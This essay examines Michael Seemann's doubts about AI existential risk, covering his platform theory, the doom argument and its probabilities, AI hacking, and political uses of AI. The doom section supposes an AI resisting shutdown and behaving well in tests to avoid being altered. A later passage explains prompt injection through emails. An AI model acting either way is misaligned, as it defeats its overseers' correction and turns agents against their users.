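# Michael Seemann's scepticism about AI existential risk and longtermism

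## Who is Michael Seemann, and what debate about AI risk does he enter?

Michael Seemann, known online as mspro, is a German cultural and media theorist who writes about digital platforms, political power and artificial intelligence. He is sceptical of AI doom, the view that advanced AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. His remarks on the subject are scattered through a German-language newsletter, among comments on party politics, war and finance. His earlier work makes his position easier to follow, because he came to AI from a theory of platforms.

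### From ctrl+verlust to Krasse Links

Seemann studied applied cultural science at Leuphana University in Lüneburg and started the blog ctrl+verlust in 2010, according to a speaker biography from the analyst firm KuppingerCole. Seemann (2014) recalled in a December post that he had been blogging since June 2005. *Kontrollverlust* means loss of control, the central idea of his first book, *Das Neue Spiel* ("The New Game", 2014). In *My Book*, his announcement of the partial English version, *Digital Tailspin*, Seemann wrote that people can no longer control the flow of data and information as they used to. He did not promise to reverse this loss but offered rules for coping with it, one of which is that power belongs to whoever controls the platform.

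Seemann developed that rule into a second book, *Die Macht der Plattformen* ("The Power of Platforms"), which was also his doctoral thesis. He was finishing it in November 2020, when the University of Hamburg (2020) introduced him as writer in residence at a research centre on sustainability. The university expected it to be published in March 2021, but the date in the book's imprint is May. In 2016 he had appeared before the Bundestag, the German parliament, as an expert on platforms.

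He turned to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that learn to predict text and underlie systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Seemann's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Large Language Models, ChatGPT und die Arbeitswelt der Zukunft* (2023) reviewed the literature on these models and their effects on work for the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the research foundation of Germany's trade union federation. He also explained the technology in a blog post, which the blog search engine Rivva dates to 25 September 2023 (*Was sind Large Language Models und wie funktionieren sie?*, 2023). Rivva also lists, without a date, his essay *KI ist ein Coup* ("AI is a coup"), on the internet, generative AI and the future of democracy.

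Most of what he now writes about AI appears in *Krasse Links*, roughly "wild links". The Goethe-Institut's short author biography, *Michael Seemann*, describes it as a weekly newsletter on politics and technology, but it has recently appeared less often, with No 83 in April 2026 and No 94 in late November. Each issue alternates long quotations from other people's articles, often in English, with Seemann's commentary in German, and it takes some care to tell the two apart. In No 94, on his personal site *Wo ist mspro?*, he reported €525.21 in reader payments for October, against the €1,500 he says he needs.

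### Platform power

In *Die Macht der Plattformen*, Seemann (2021) argued that platforms have a more basic kind of power, which he named *Plattformmacht* (platform power) and roughly defined as network power plus control regimes. He saw what people usually mean when they call platforms powerful (money, market dominance, large amounts of data and political influence) as largely the effects of this power.

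Network power comes from other people's choices. A messaging service becomes more useful with everyone who joins, so a popular standard attracts still more users without anyone ordering them to join, and eventually the disadvantages of staying outside become too great. Seemann's example is the internet. In the early 1980s, people described it as a network between networks that would leave the existing ones alone. But every operator who wanted to be reachable had to adopt the Internet Protocol, and once everyone used it, there was little reason to run a second protocol alongside it. Seemann calls this stage infrastructure hegemony.

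Seemann identifies six control regimes, which are ways for an operator to intervene in the connections, for instance by deciding who gets access or what a search returns. At full strength, they give the operator what he calls platform sovereignty, the ability to change at any time which connections are possible, even against users' expectations. Apple exercised it when it dropped the headphone jack, and Google does so whenever a change to its algorithm makes website owners lose visitors.

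The two components are in tension. The internet has enormous network power and very little central control. BitTorrent, a protocol for sharing files, has no operator whom a court could shut down. Napster, the music exchange launched in 1999 whose story runs through the book, had plenty of both. Its control led to its downfall, because a judge showed that the company could intervene in what its users swapped. Napster had gathered existing ties between listeners and songs into its own database, where it could search and cut them. Seemann calls this *Graphnahme*, a term he borrows from the media scholar Christoph Engemann. It means the seizure of a network of relations, on the model of seizing land.

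In this theory, technology makes some behaviour more likely without dictating it. Seemann's example is the printing press, which helped make the Reformation possible but did not produce it. The theory is well suited to questions about who operates a system and who would lose too much by leaving it, but less useful for thinking about a machine that pursues its own aims, the kind at the centre of the argument Seemann doubts.

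He has since extended the theory from platforms to dependence in general. In No 94 he defined *Fallhöhe* (literally the height of a possible fall, written K_F_ab) as the gap between one's current path and one's best fallback. He treats risk, dependence, value and power as names for this one quantity. A shop that gets all its customers through one search engine has a large *Fallhöhe*, and so would a firm that had forgotten how to work without a chatbot.

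Seemann still worries about AI. In *Warum wir abhängiger sind als wir denken* ("Why we are more dependent than we think"), he remarked that a podcast conversation about his theory became "rather apocalyptic" towards the end. In No 83, in April 2026, he wrote that he was convinced nobody had yet seen the real accident of the transformer, the network design on which LLMs run. He took the idea from the French theorist Paul Virilio, who held that every technology produces its own kind of accident. Seemann added that the accident can come long after the technology is introduced, as Three Mile Island did, 24 years after the start of civil nuclear power. He expects chatbot errors to build up unnoticed because people have stopped checking, a catastrophe of misplaced trust that does not require a machine with a will.

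The same issue contains a small piece of mathematics. Seemann values a course of action as

Q = p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure)

where p is the chance that it succeeds and U is the benefit or harm that results. If failure can mean one's own death, he sets U(failure) at minus infinity. The whole sum is then minus infinity for any p below 1, and nobody should ever get into a car. People drive anyway, he suggests, because they round p up.

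### The case for AI doom

The argument that AI poses an existential risk starts from what machines could do, whether or not they are evil or conscious. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans across most mental tasks, and a superintelligence would far exceed them. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is a mental task. A machine better than people at all such tasks could therefore design an even better one, and the gap between machines and people might widen quickly.

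The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Engineers also cannot write good goals directly into a neural network. They reward certain outputs during training and keep whatever internal mechanisms produce them. The resulting system may have the intended goal or a different one that happened to earn the same rewards, and the two can look identical until circumstances change. A system that understood its own situation might even behave well in tests because it expected its developers to alter it otherwise.

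An odd goal becomes dangerous through what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, a system will usually get further if it keeps running, nobody rewrites its aims, and it has more money and computing power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. If the system also plans, persuades and breaks into computers better than people do, they may be unable to correct a mistake in its goal after they notice it. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure of such a system might leave nobody able to do so.

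Every step is open to doubt, and Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put numbers on them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Each number assumes that the earlier steps have come true:

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
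| Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do, yet still tempting to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent; Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The table also shows how much a given doubt changes the total. Someone who thinks current methods will not lead to such systems, and so puts the first line at 5 per cent instead of 65, gets a total of about 0.4 per cent. Someone who accepts the first line but trusts engineers to solve the problem in the third is making a quite different objection.

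People who accept the argument disagree widely about how likely the outcome is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, consider the danger serious but not certain. LeCun rejects the argument. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 5 per cent. Only a minority, then, think doom is likely. The more common worry is that a chance of this size is far too high to accept.

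### Effective altruism, longtermism and Bostrom's arithmetic

Much of the early money for research on this problem came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. It took shape from 2009 around the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Members first supported conventional causes, giving to the charities they calculated did the most good per dollar, such as distributors of malaria nets.

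Longtermism extends this accounting to future people. It holds that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or in its strong form the overriding one. On this view, a person born in a thousand years counts as much as a person alive today. There may be vastly more people still to come than have ever lived.

Bostrom worked out what follows in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or, at a century each, 10^16 lives. Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10^-8. The expected gain is

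10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

or a hundred million lives. For the roughly eight billion people now alive, the same reduction is worth 80 expected lives. Almost the entire result therefore comes from people who do not yet exist, and it depends on counting them in full and on letting a tiny probability multiply an enormous stake without any discount. It also takes for granted that someone can tell a project that lowers the risk by 10^-8 from one that does nothing, or that raises it.

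Seemann's formula for everyday risk has the same structure, and the same problem when one term is large enough to dominate the others. He concludes that people manage by rounding, which Bostrom declines to do.

Concern about AI does not depend on longtermism. A 5 per cent chance that everyone alive dies amounts to 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. An objection to longtermism can therefore rule out the astronomical numbers without refuting the estimates in Carlsmith's table.

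### The two statements of 2023

Most Germans who came across these ideas did so in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. On 20 March the German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and government, published a long report on humans and machines, covering medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. Within days, a far more drastic open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, was in the news. Its signatories, among them Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of civilisation.

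On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no pause or other measure. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of the companies building the most advanced systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. German newspapers and broadcasters reported both appeals. Seemann published his blog post on what language models are and how they work just under four months after the second.

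## Why does Seemann doubt that language models lead to superintelligence?

Seemann bases his doubt on his account of what a language model is. He developed this account in stages from 2023 onwards, and by November 2026 he had moved the limit he drew earlier.

### A map made of language

*Ein Job für die KI* (2023), a summary of Seemann's 2023 study in the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's Böckler Impuls, does not yet set a fixed limit on what language models can do. According to the summary, a model that learns to predict text also learns to hold complex conversations, follow instructions and solve reasoning problems. Seemann found serious gaps in knowledge, errors of logic and hallucinations (invented facts and sources) in every existing model. He thought hallucination was probably built into the way the models work, but also that their possibilities were far from exhausted. He urged the public to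 defend the future value of human work against the *Apokalyptiker*, the prophets of doom of the AI revolution. The summary mentions neither AGI nor extinction. The dangers he named were in the workplace: translators and call-centre staff losing their jobs, employers measuring how carefully people write their emails, and firms coming to depend on outside AI providers.

A year later, in his essay *Thicket of meanings* (2024), Seemann explained where the abilities come from. Training gives every word a position in a space with very many dimensions, based on how it relates to all the other words. The position of "king" minus "man" plus "woman" leads to "queen". A sentence is a route through this space. The prompt is the start of the route, and the model continues it in a plausible direction. Seemann thinks reasoning works the same way on a larger scale, using general templates the model has learned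 for tasks such as algebra or interpreting a poem. The AI researcher François Chollet calls such templates "programs". On this account, a model can do well in exams without an inner picture of the world.

Seemann compares the machine's map to a footprint, which lacks much of what makes a foot, because the map leaves out the emotional, social and material sides of meaning. But he also says that human thinking consists largely of the same kind of route-finding, which weakens any argument based on the mechanism alone. If people can do a lot by following learned routes, a machine might too. How much it can do then depends on which tasks require the missing sides of meaning, and the essay does not settle that.

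### A model of our expectations

In *Krasse Links No 51* (spring 2025), Seemann called AGI a vague hope. He adopted a phrase from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had argued that models may develop huge "bags of heuristics", or rules of thumb, instead of compact models of a situation. Seemann added that a person could not write these rules down and that the bag was unimaginably big. He suggested that with hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), it might hold a solution for every variant of a problem, or for 89 per cent of them, which would also be enough.

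Seemann himself described LLMs as a model of our expectations. Writers choose each word according to what they expect readers to associate with it. Their text therefore reflects their guesses about other people's expectations, and an LLM learns those patterns in training. Any machine-learning system learns to navigate one environment, such as the game of Go for DeepMind's AlphaGo or meanings for an LLM. It can find new and sometimes useful paths within that environment, but Seemann wrote that an LLM can never find paths outside our expectations.

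Seemann argues that language models produce correct sentences either because they understand or because meaning is encoded in language itself. He sets the first explanation aside and builds on the second, which leaves a gap in his argument because both could be true. A system might come to understand things by extracting the meaning encoded in language.

The word "never" is also ambiguous. If the claim is only that a model works with concepts people already have, no result could refute it, and it would also be true of most human discoveries. If the claim is that a model cannot find what nobody expected, AlphaGo was already a reason for caution. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then from the wins and losses in games it played against itself. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake.

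In the same issue, Seemann discussed reinforcement learning as a source of damage. OpenAI's o3 model had hallucinated on 33 per cent of the questions in a test about people, roughly twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. He suspected that training hard for benchmarks pulls at a few points of the network and slightly distorts the rest.

### What changes when a computer can check the answer

By late November 2026, in *Krasse Links No 94*, Seemann gave such training a far larger place in his account. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from a model that has already learned from text. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each result, for instance by comparing it with a known answer or by running the code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct results. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden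 Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe the method as practical and scalable for mathematics, code and other structured tasks. Seemann concludes that models improve wherever a computer can test their output against the truth, which is why they are mastering coding, hacking and parts of mathematics.

This replaces the limit he described in 2025, although he does not say so. In the terms of No 51, RLVR gives a language model a second environment besides text. A test program accepts a solution whether or not a reader would have expected it. The limit now separates work that a computer can check from work that needs judgement.

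The Riemann hypothesis shows how much can be checked. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Seemann considered the problem probably solved but passed on a remaining doubt from an article on the German technology site Heise. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step but cannot guarantee that the formal statement matches Riemann's conjecture. Seemann argued that only human judgement can establish that, and only once somebody understands the proof well enough.

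He is right that people have to compare the two statements, but they can do so without understanding the proof. They only need to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, a tiny part of the 17 million lines. The doubt is now settled. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, a day after its release on 20 November. Alpöge guided the approach, so the machine did not work alone. Still, mathematicians had looked for such a path for more than 160 years, and it is hard to see how it lay within their expectations in any useful sense.

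### Research without an answer key

Seemann relies on an article by the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who drew on an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so that no agent could look up the findings. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and rented processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's two papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

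The agents did all the engineering. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in a loop of errors. But they lacked judgement. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers rejected its drafts, it added caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders knew that a machine had written them.

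Seemann connects these dead ends with a theorem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. The core of the argument is the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a program P will eventually stop on a given input. Then someone could write a program D that takes any program P, asks H whether P stops when its input is its own code, and does the opposite:

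- if H answers "P stops", D runs for ever;
- if H answers "P runs for ever", D stops.

When D is given its own code, it stops only if H's output is that it runs for ever, and it runs for ever only if H's output is that it stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. A procedure that decided provability would make H possible, so it cannot exist either.

Finding a proof is different. A machine can go through all possible texts in order of length and check each one. It will reach a proof if there is one, but otherwise it will search for ever. Seemann places AI in exactly this position, where a yes can be confirmed but a no cannot, and writes that the machine can find but cannot give up.

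He calls the comparison a metaphor, and it cannot be much more than that. Turing's result limits every algorithm, so it gives no reason to expect less from language models than from any other program. Nor has anyone shown that human mathematicians escape it, since they too worked on Riemann's conjecture without knowing whether a proof existed. The theorem also rules out only a procedure that is right in every case. Whether a statement has a proof of at most a million symbols is decidable in principle, because the list of candidates is finite. A program needs only one line of code to give up after six days or ten failures. It is harder to give up at a sensible moment, which requires weighing the effort of continuing against the chance of success, but Turing's theorem does not rule out a machine that does this well.

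The logs also fit the metaphor badly. Both agents in the experiment abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. They gave up on good ideas too early, then stuck with a weak design, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unused.

Agents do far better at research whose results can be scored. Anthropic had nine of them work on the problem of using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000, though their combined running time was 800 hours.

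Such results matter for superintelligence because I. J. Good's argument needs machines that improve machines. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect quick progress on whatever can be checked, but no explosion. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a formula for how far a partial speed-up helps. If AI does a share s of the work 100 times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

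1 / ((1 − s) + s/100)

The factor is about 2 for half the work and about 17 for 95 per cent of it. The conclusion therefore depends on how much of AI research is hard to check, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know.

The resistant share may also shrink. In their experiment, the AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, and a reliable AI reviewer could provide the reward for training. It is unclear whether these reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and an indiscriminate critic would have rejected them too. Seemann himself has reported another way the share could shrink. In *Krasse Links* No 81, from April 2026, he quoted a magazine article about Mercor, a company through which professionals write ideal answers for AI systems and detailed checklists of what makes an answer good. A checklist turns part of an expert's judgement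 into something a computer can score.

Seemann would reply that the result only looks like judgement. In No 94 he takes from the philosopher Jacques Derrida the idea that only the undecidable can really be decided, while everything else is calculation. He argues that people lose something when they formalise a question until it appears decidable, because only a vulnerable, embodied being can take responsibility for the answer. This argument is about who should decide. It doesn't limit what a machine can do, since a system could choose better experiments than any scientist without being responsible for anything.

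### How much does the risk argument need?

The case for AI doom does not require a machine that is good at everything. Carlsmith's first step does require systems that plan and act strategically at a high level, and agents that stick with a failing design are poor strategists. To that extent, the evidence Seemann cites counts against an early catastrophe. But the fields he lists as falling to AI include hacking, which is one way for a system to copy itself to other computers or get money. Most of what a power-seeking system would want is also easy to measure: whether it is still running, how much money it has, how many processors it controls. The kind of training Seemann describes could in principle make a model very good at getting these things, even if it remained a mediocre scientist.

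People can supply the missing judgement, too. A group with a plan and a model that can break into the systems of power grids or hospitals could do enormous damage without any superintelligence. But to cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control, a system would have to hold on to what it had seized, perhaps for years, against people who keep changing their tactics, and it would have no test program to check in advance which response will work. A lasting weakness in open-ended work would support Seemann's case most strongly for these outcomes.

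## Do warnings about AI serve the companies and hide present questions of power?

Hacking is the AI danger Seemann accepts most readily, and it also prompts his sharpest attack on the companies that warn about it. Critics of AI doom often conflate two independent claims. The first is that warnings about AI danger serve the companies that build AI. The second is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention from present harms and questions of power. Seemann makes the first claim about computer security, but the second is much harder to find in his writing.

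### Selling the fix

In *Krasse Links No 94*, Seemann recommended an interview with Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security. Stamos said that computer security had long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. Only a few hundred people could find the best-hidden flaws and write reliable code to exploit them, and a serious attack also needed a team. With AI, beginners now have much of that skill. Stamos said he could use the Mac on his desk to work out which flaw a Microsoft patch fixed and write a working attack, though this still took some expertise.

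Seemann does not dismiss this as hype. He argues that the cost of starting an attack is falling towards zero while the cost of maintaining systems rises sharply, and he suspects this is only the beginning. He also explains why language models create new security holes. Engineers have spent decades trying to keep data apart from instructions, so that a computer does not run whatever someone sends it. Processors have a setting, the NX bit, that marks parts of memory as data only. Seemann writes that there is no NX bit for language. A language model receives both data and instructions as text, so an email can contain a command that an AI agent carries out when it reads the message.

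Seemann objects that the companies creating the danger also profit from it. He quotes at length from Zeb Larson's *Fast Company* article "Break the internet, then sell the fix". Larson observes that AI companies talk loudest about the danger. Sam Altman doubts that anyone can patch all the bugs, and Jason Clinton of Anthropic speaks of a "vulnerability tsunami". The companies also offer themselves as the best protection, and OpenAI runs a programme called Patch the Planet that searches open-source software for flaws. Seemann adds one sentence of his own, in which he likens OpenAI and Anthropic to mafia bosses who sit on the *Fallhöhe* (height of fall) they have created and present themselves as the solution.

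An invented example shows what *Fallhöhe*, the gap between a path and its best fallback, is worth to a blackmailer. A hospital's computer network is worth 100 to it per day. If the network fails, the staff go back to paper, which is worth 30. The *Fallhöhe* is

100 − 30 = 70

Anyone who can bring the network down can demand up to 70 a day to leave it alone, and if only one party can protect it, that party can charge nearly as much. If the staff practise working on paper until that fallback is worth 60, neither can ask for more than 40.

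By this definition, AI has raised the chance of a fall, but the AI companies did not create most of the *Fallhöhe*. Hospitals depended on networks long before chatbots, and Stamos says the flaws were always there. If the risk of an outage on a given day rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the hospital's expected daily loss rises from 0.7 to 3.5, and protection becomes worth five times as much, although the *Fallhöhe* is still 70. Seemann is more exact just before the Larson passage, where he writes that cheap attacks put the *Fallhöhe* of all running systems at risk. The companies do increase the *Fallhöhe* itself when customers hand work to AI agents and forget how to do it any other way.

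The mafia comparison is also weak because a mafia boss decides whether the shop burns, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can call off attackers who use somebody else's model. Looking for flaws to report them is also ordinary security work, and software companies were paying outsiders to do it long before AI. It still carries a risk, as Stamos's own example shows, because attackers can learn from every patch where the hole was. The comparison is still right about the conflict of interest. Companies whose products make attacks cheaper also sell the defence, so they have a reason to describe the threat as large and their own models as indispensable.

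In No 51, Seemann attacked the promise of AGI, writing that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was lobbying for us to burn 99 per cent of our resources on a vague hope. No 94 describes how the industry finances itself. Nvidia, which makes the chips, lends money to its customers, who pledge the chips as security, and Seemann calls this a circular cash pump. An industry that needs so much money benefits when investors believe in enormously powerful machines. A warning that the machines may become too powerful can strengthen that belief just as a promise can. Seemann does not make this last point in either issue, nor does he accuse people who warn of extinction of doing it for money. But the claim about the companies' interests applies to AI doom only if warnings can have this effect.

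### What a motive proves

A motive to warn affects how much anyone should learn from a warning, though it does not make the warning false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that you put the chance of some danger at 10 per cent. A company that profits from alarm would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not, so its warning should raise your estimate only to about 11 per cent. A scientist who risks ridicule by speaking up would warn with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not, so the scientist's warning alone should raise your estimate from 10 to about 36 per cent.

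Even if critics are right that a company's warnings serve its interests, that is only a reason to set aside the company's word and look for other evidence. Such evidence is easy to find for hacking, because a security expert can test the claim. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, so it matters more whether people with nothing to sell are also worried.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories of the 2023 open letter why they had called for a pause. The two, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Some of these ran companies, but many were academics, including the robot ethicist Alan Winfield and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Almost none had much hope that the pause would happen. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with nearly every line,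 but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

These signatories do not fit a simple version of the claim that AI warnings serve the companies' interests, because they were asking the companies to slow down. But their signatures are weak evidence for AI doom, since a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They worried about systems nobody understands, false information, phishing, lost jobs and concentrated power. A few, such as the software researcher James Koppel, did put existential risk first. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is very small and biased, and people who answer such an email may differ from those who ignore it.

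In September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the chance of extinction from AI above 10 per cent, as Semafor reported in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, responded by defending its safety record, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The warning therefore hardly served as advertising for the company. The month before, Gizmodo had cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's prospectus would list public hostility to AI as a key risk for investors.

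The sale still went ahead, and Seemann calls it the largest stock-market flotation in history. Talk of extinction evidently did not frighten investors away. They may have taken it as a sign of how powerful the product was, as the interest claim would predict, or ignored it.

### What being thought dangerous cost Anthropic

A reputation for danger can also quickly lose a company its customers. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from others at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called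 the step unprecedented. The department had long held that using software over the internet was not an export.

The government acted because it feared hacking. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a narrow trick that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. The mafia comparison would suggest the opposite response, but Anthropic's product was off the market, so the company had good reason to make the threat sound small.

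On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that he lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and that the company said it would restore access the next day. The models had been unavailable for nearly three weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

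The episode is weak evidence about extinction warnings, because nobody in the government cited extinction. Politics may also have played a part. The government did not publish its reasons, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reported speculation that officials had singled the company out. The Department of War had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Still, the order shows that fear of a product can bring government restrictions as well as publicity. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone investing in something powerful enough to scare people should have expected the government to step in.

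The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure, which supports Seemann's view. Officials evidently thought the model too dangerous for general use but too useful to withhold from defenders. A company in that position can still sell its model as protection in July after being harmed by the alarm in June.

Anthropic also repeated in its statement that the government should have a legal power to block unsafe models, under clear and fair rules. That power would apply to Anthropic too, and the company had just experienced what its use could mean. This counts against the cynical reading that Anthropic wants rules only established companies can afford.

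### What Seemann puts first

The newsletter mostly discusses AI dangers that involve people with power over others. In No 51, in spring 2025, Seemann discussed DOGE, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which was pulling together data from across the American government. He quoted an *Atlantic* article on what a government could do with tax, travel and health records in one place. He forecast that language models would work through lists of political opponents, find something in the data to hold against each of them, and draft the indictment or deportation request. He called this "Brandolini's lawfare", after the rule of thumb that refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it. The accusations would not have to be true, because answering them would wear people down anyway.

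He also worries, for a similar reason, about control over what chatbots say. He calls language models weapons for mass speech acts, because whoever adjusts their answers can make a way of talking seem normal to millions of people at once. In No 51 he predicted that Musk would eventually succeed in driving "wokeness" out of his chatbot Grok. A few months later, *Krasse Links No 66* carried a *New York Times* report on the attempt. Grok had given misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic, and the next day's version gave low fertility rates instead. The newspaper's tests also showed the limits of such control, since by 11 July 2025 updates had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the questions but to the left on about a third.

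In *Krasse Links No 83*, from April 2026, Seemann discussed a manifesto by Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis to armies and governments. In it, Palantir announced that a new era of deterrence built on AI would follow the atomic age. Seemann called that claim AI hype and the whole text a "tech-fascist" programme. He expects this programme to become the dominant agenda after Trump, championed by J. D. Vance, Marco Rubio and the tech oligarchs. He predicts that Europeans will think with relief that the adults are back and sign every agreement put in front of them.

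Gaza is his gravest case. *Krasse Links No 75*, from December 2025, quoted a Palestinian journalist on life under surveillance there, and No 94 took up Eyal Weizman's review of *NAZA*, a film in which Israeli soldiers describe their targeting systems. One of these, Lavender, used phone data to estimate whether someone belonged to Hamas. According to Weizman, 85 per cent certainty was enough, and officers took an average of twenty seconds to authorise a target. The default rule accepted twenty civilian deaths for each low-level fighter. With 70,000 people marked as targets, that comes to

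70,000 × 20 = 1,400,000

in a territory of just over two million. One of the soldiers drew the same conclusion, that the rule would have allowed the army to kill everyone in Gaza.

Seemann argues that such systems speed up the killing and also let people disown it. The programmer can say they only wrote code, the legal officer that they only set a number, and the officer who approved the strike that they trusted the system. In this case, people give up the decision themselves, and the machine makes that easier.

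Seemann does not claim in No 51 or No 94 that talk of extinction distracts from these subjects. He writes about them without mentioning extinction, which shows what he finds urgent but not what he thinks keeps other people from seeing it. The claim does appear elsewhere, including in a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, and in Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*.

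His remarks on Gaza could support an argument of this kind. If people get used to speaking of AI as something with aims of its own, an officer will find it easier to say that the system decided. Lins Costa (2026) similarly argues in *The Ghost in the Grammar* that safety researchers wrongly treat models as agents with intentions, and that this hinders understanding, above all in armies and companies. But people who fear a loss of human control also worry about officials who approve a machine's proposal after twenty seconds.

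### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items differed in topic but not in tone.

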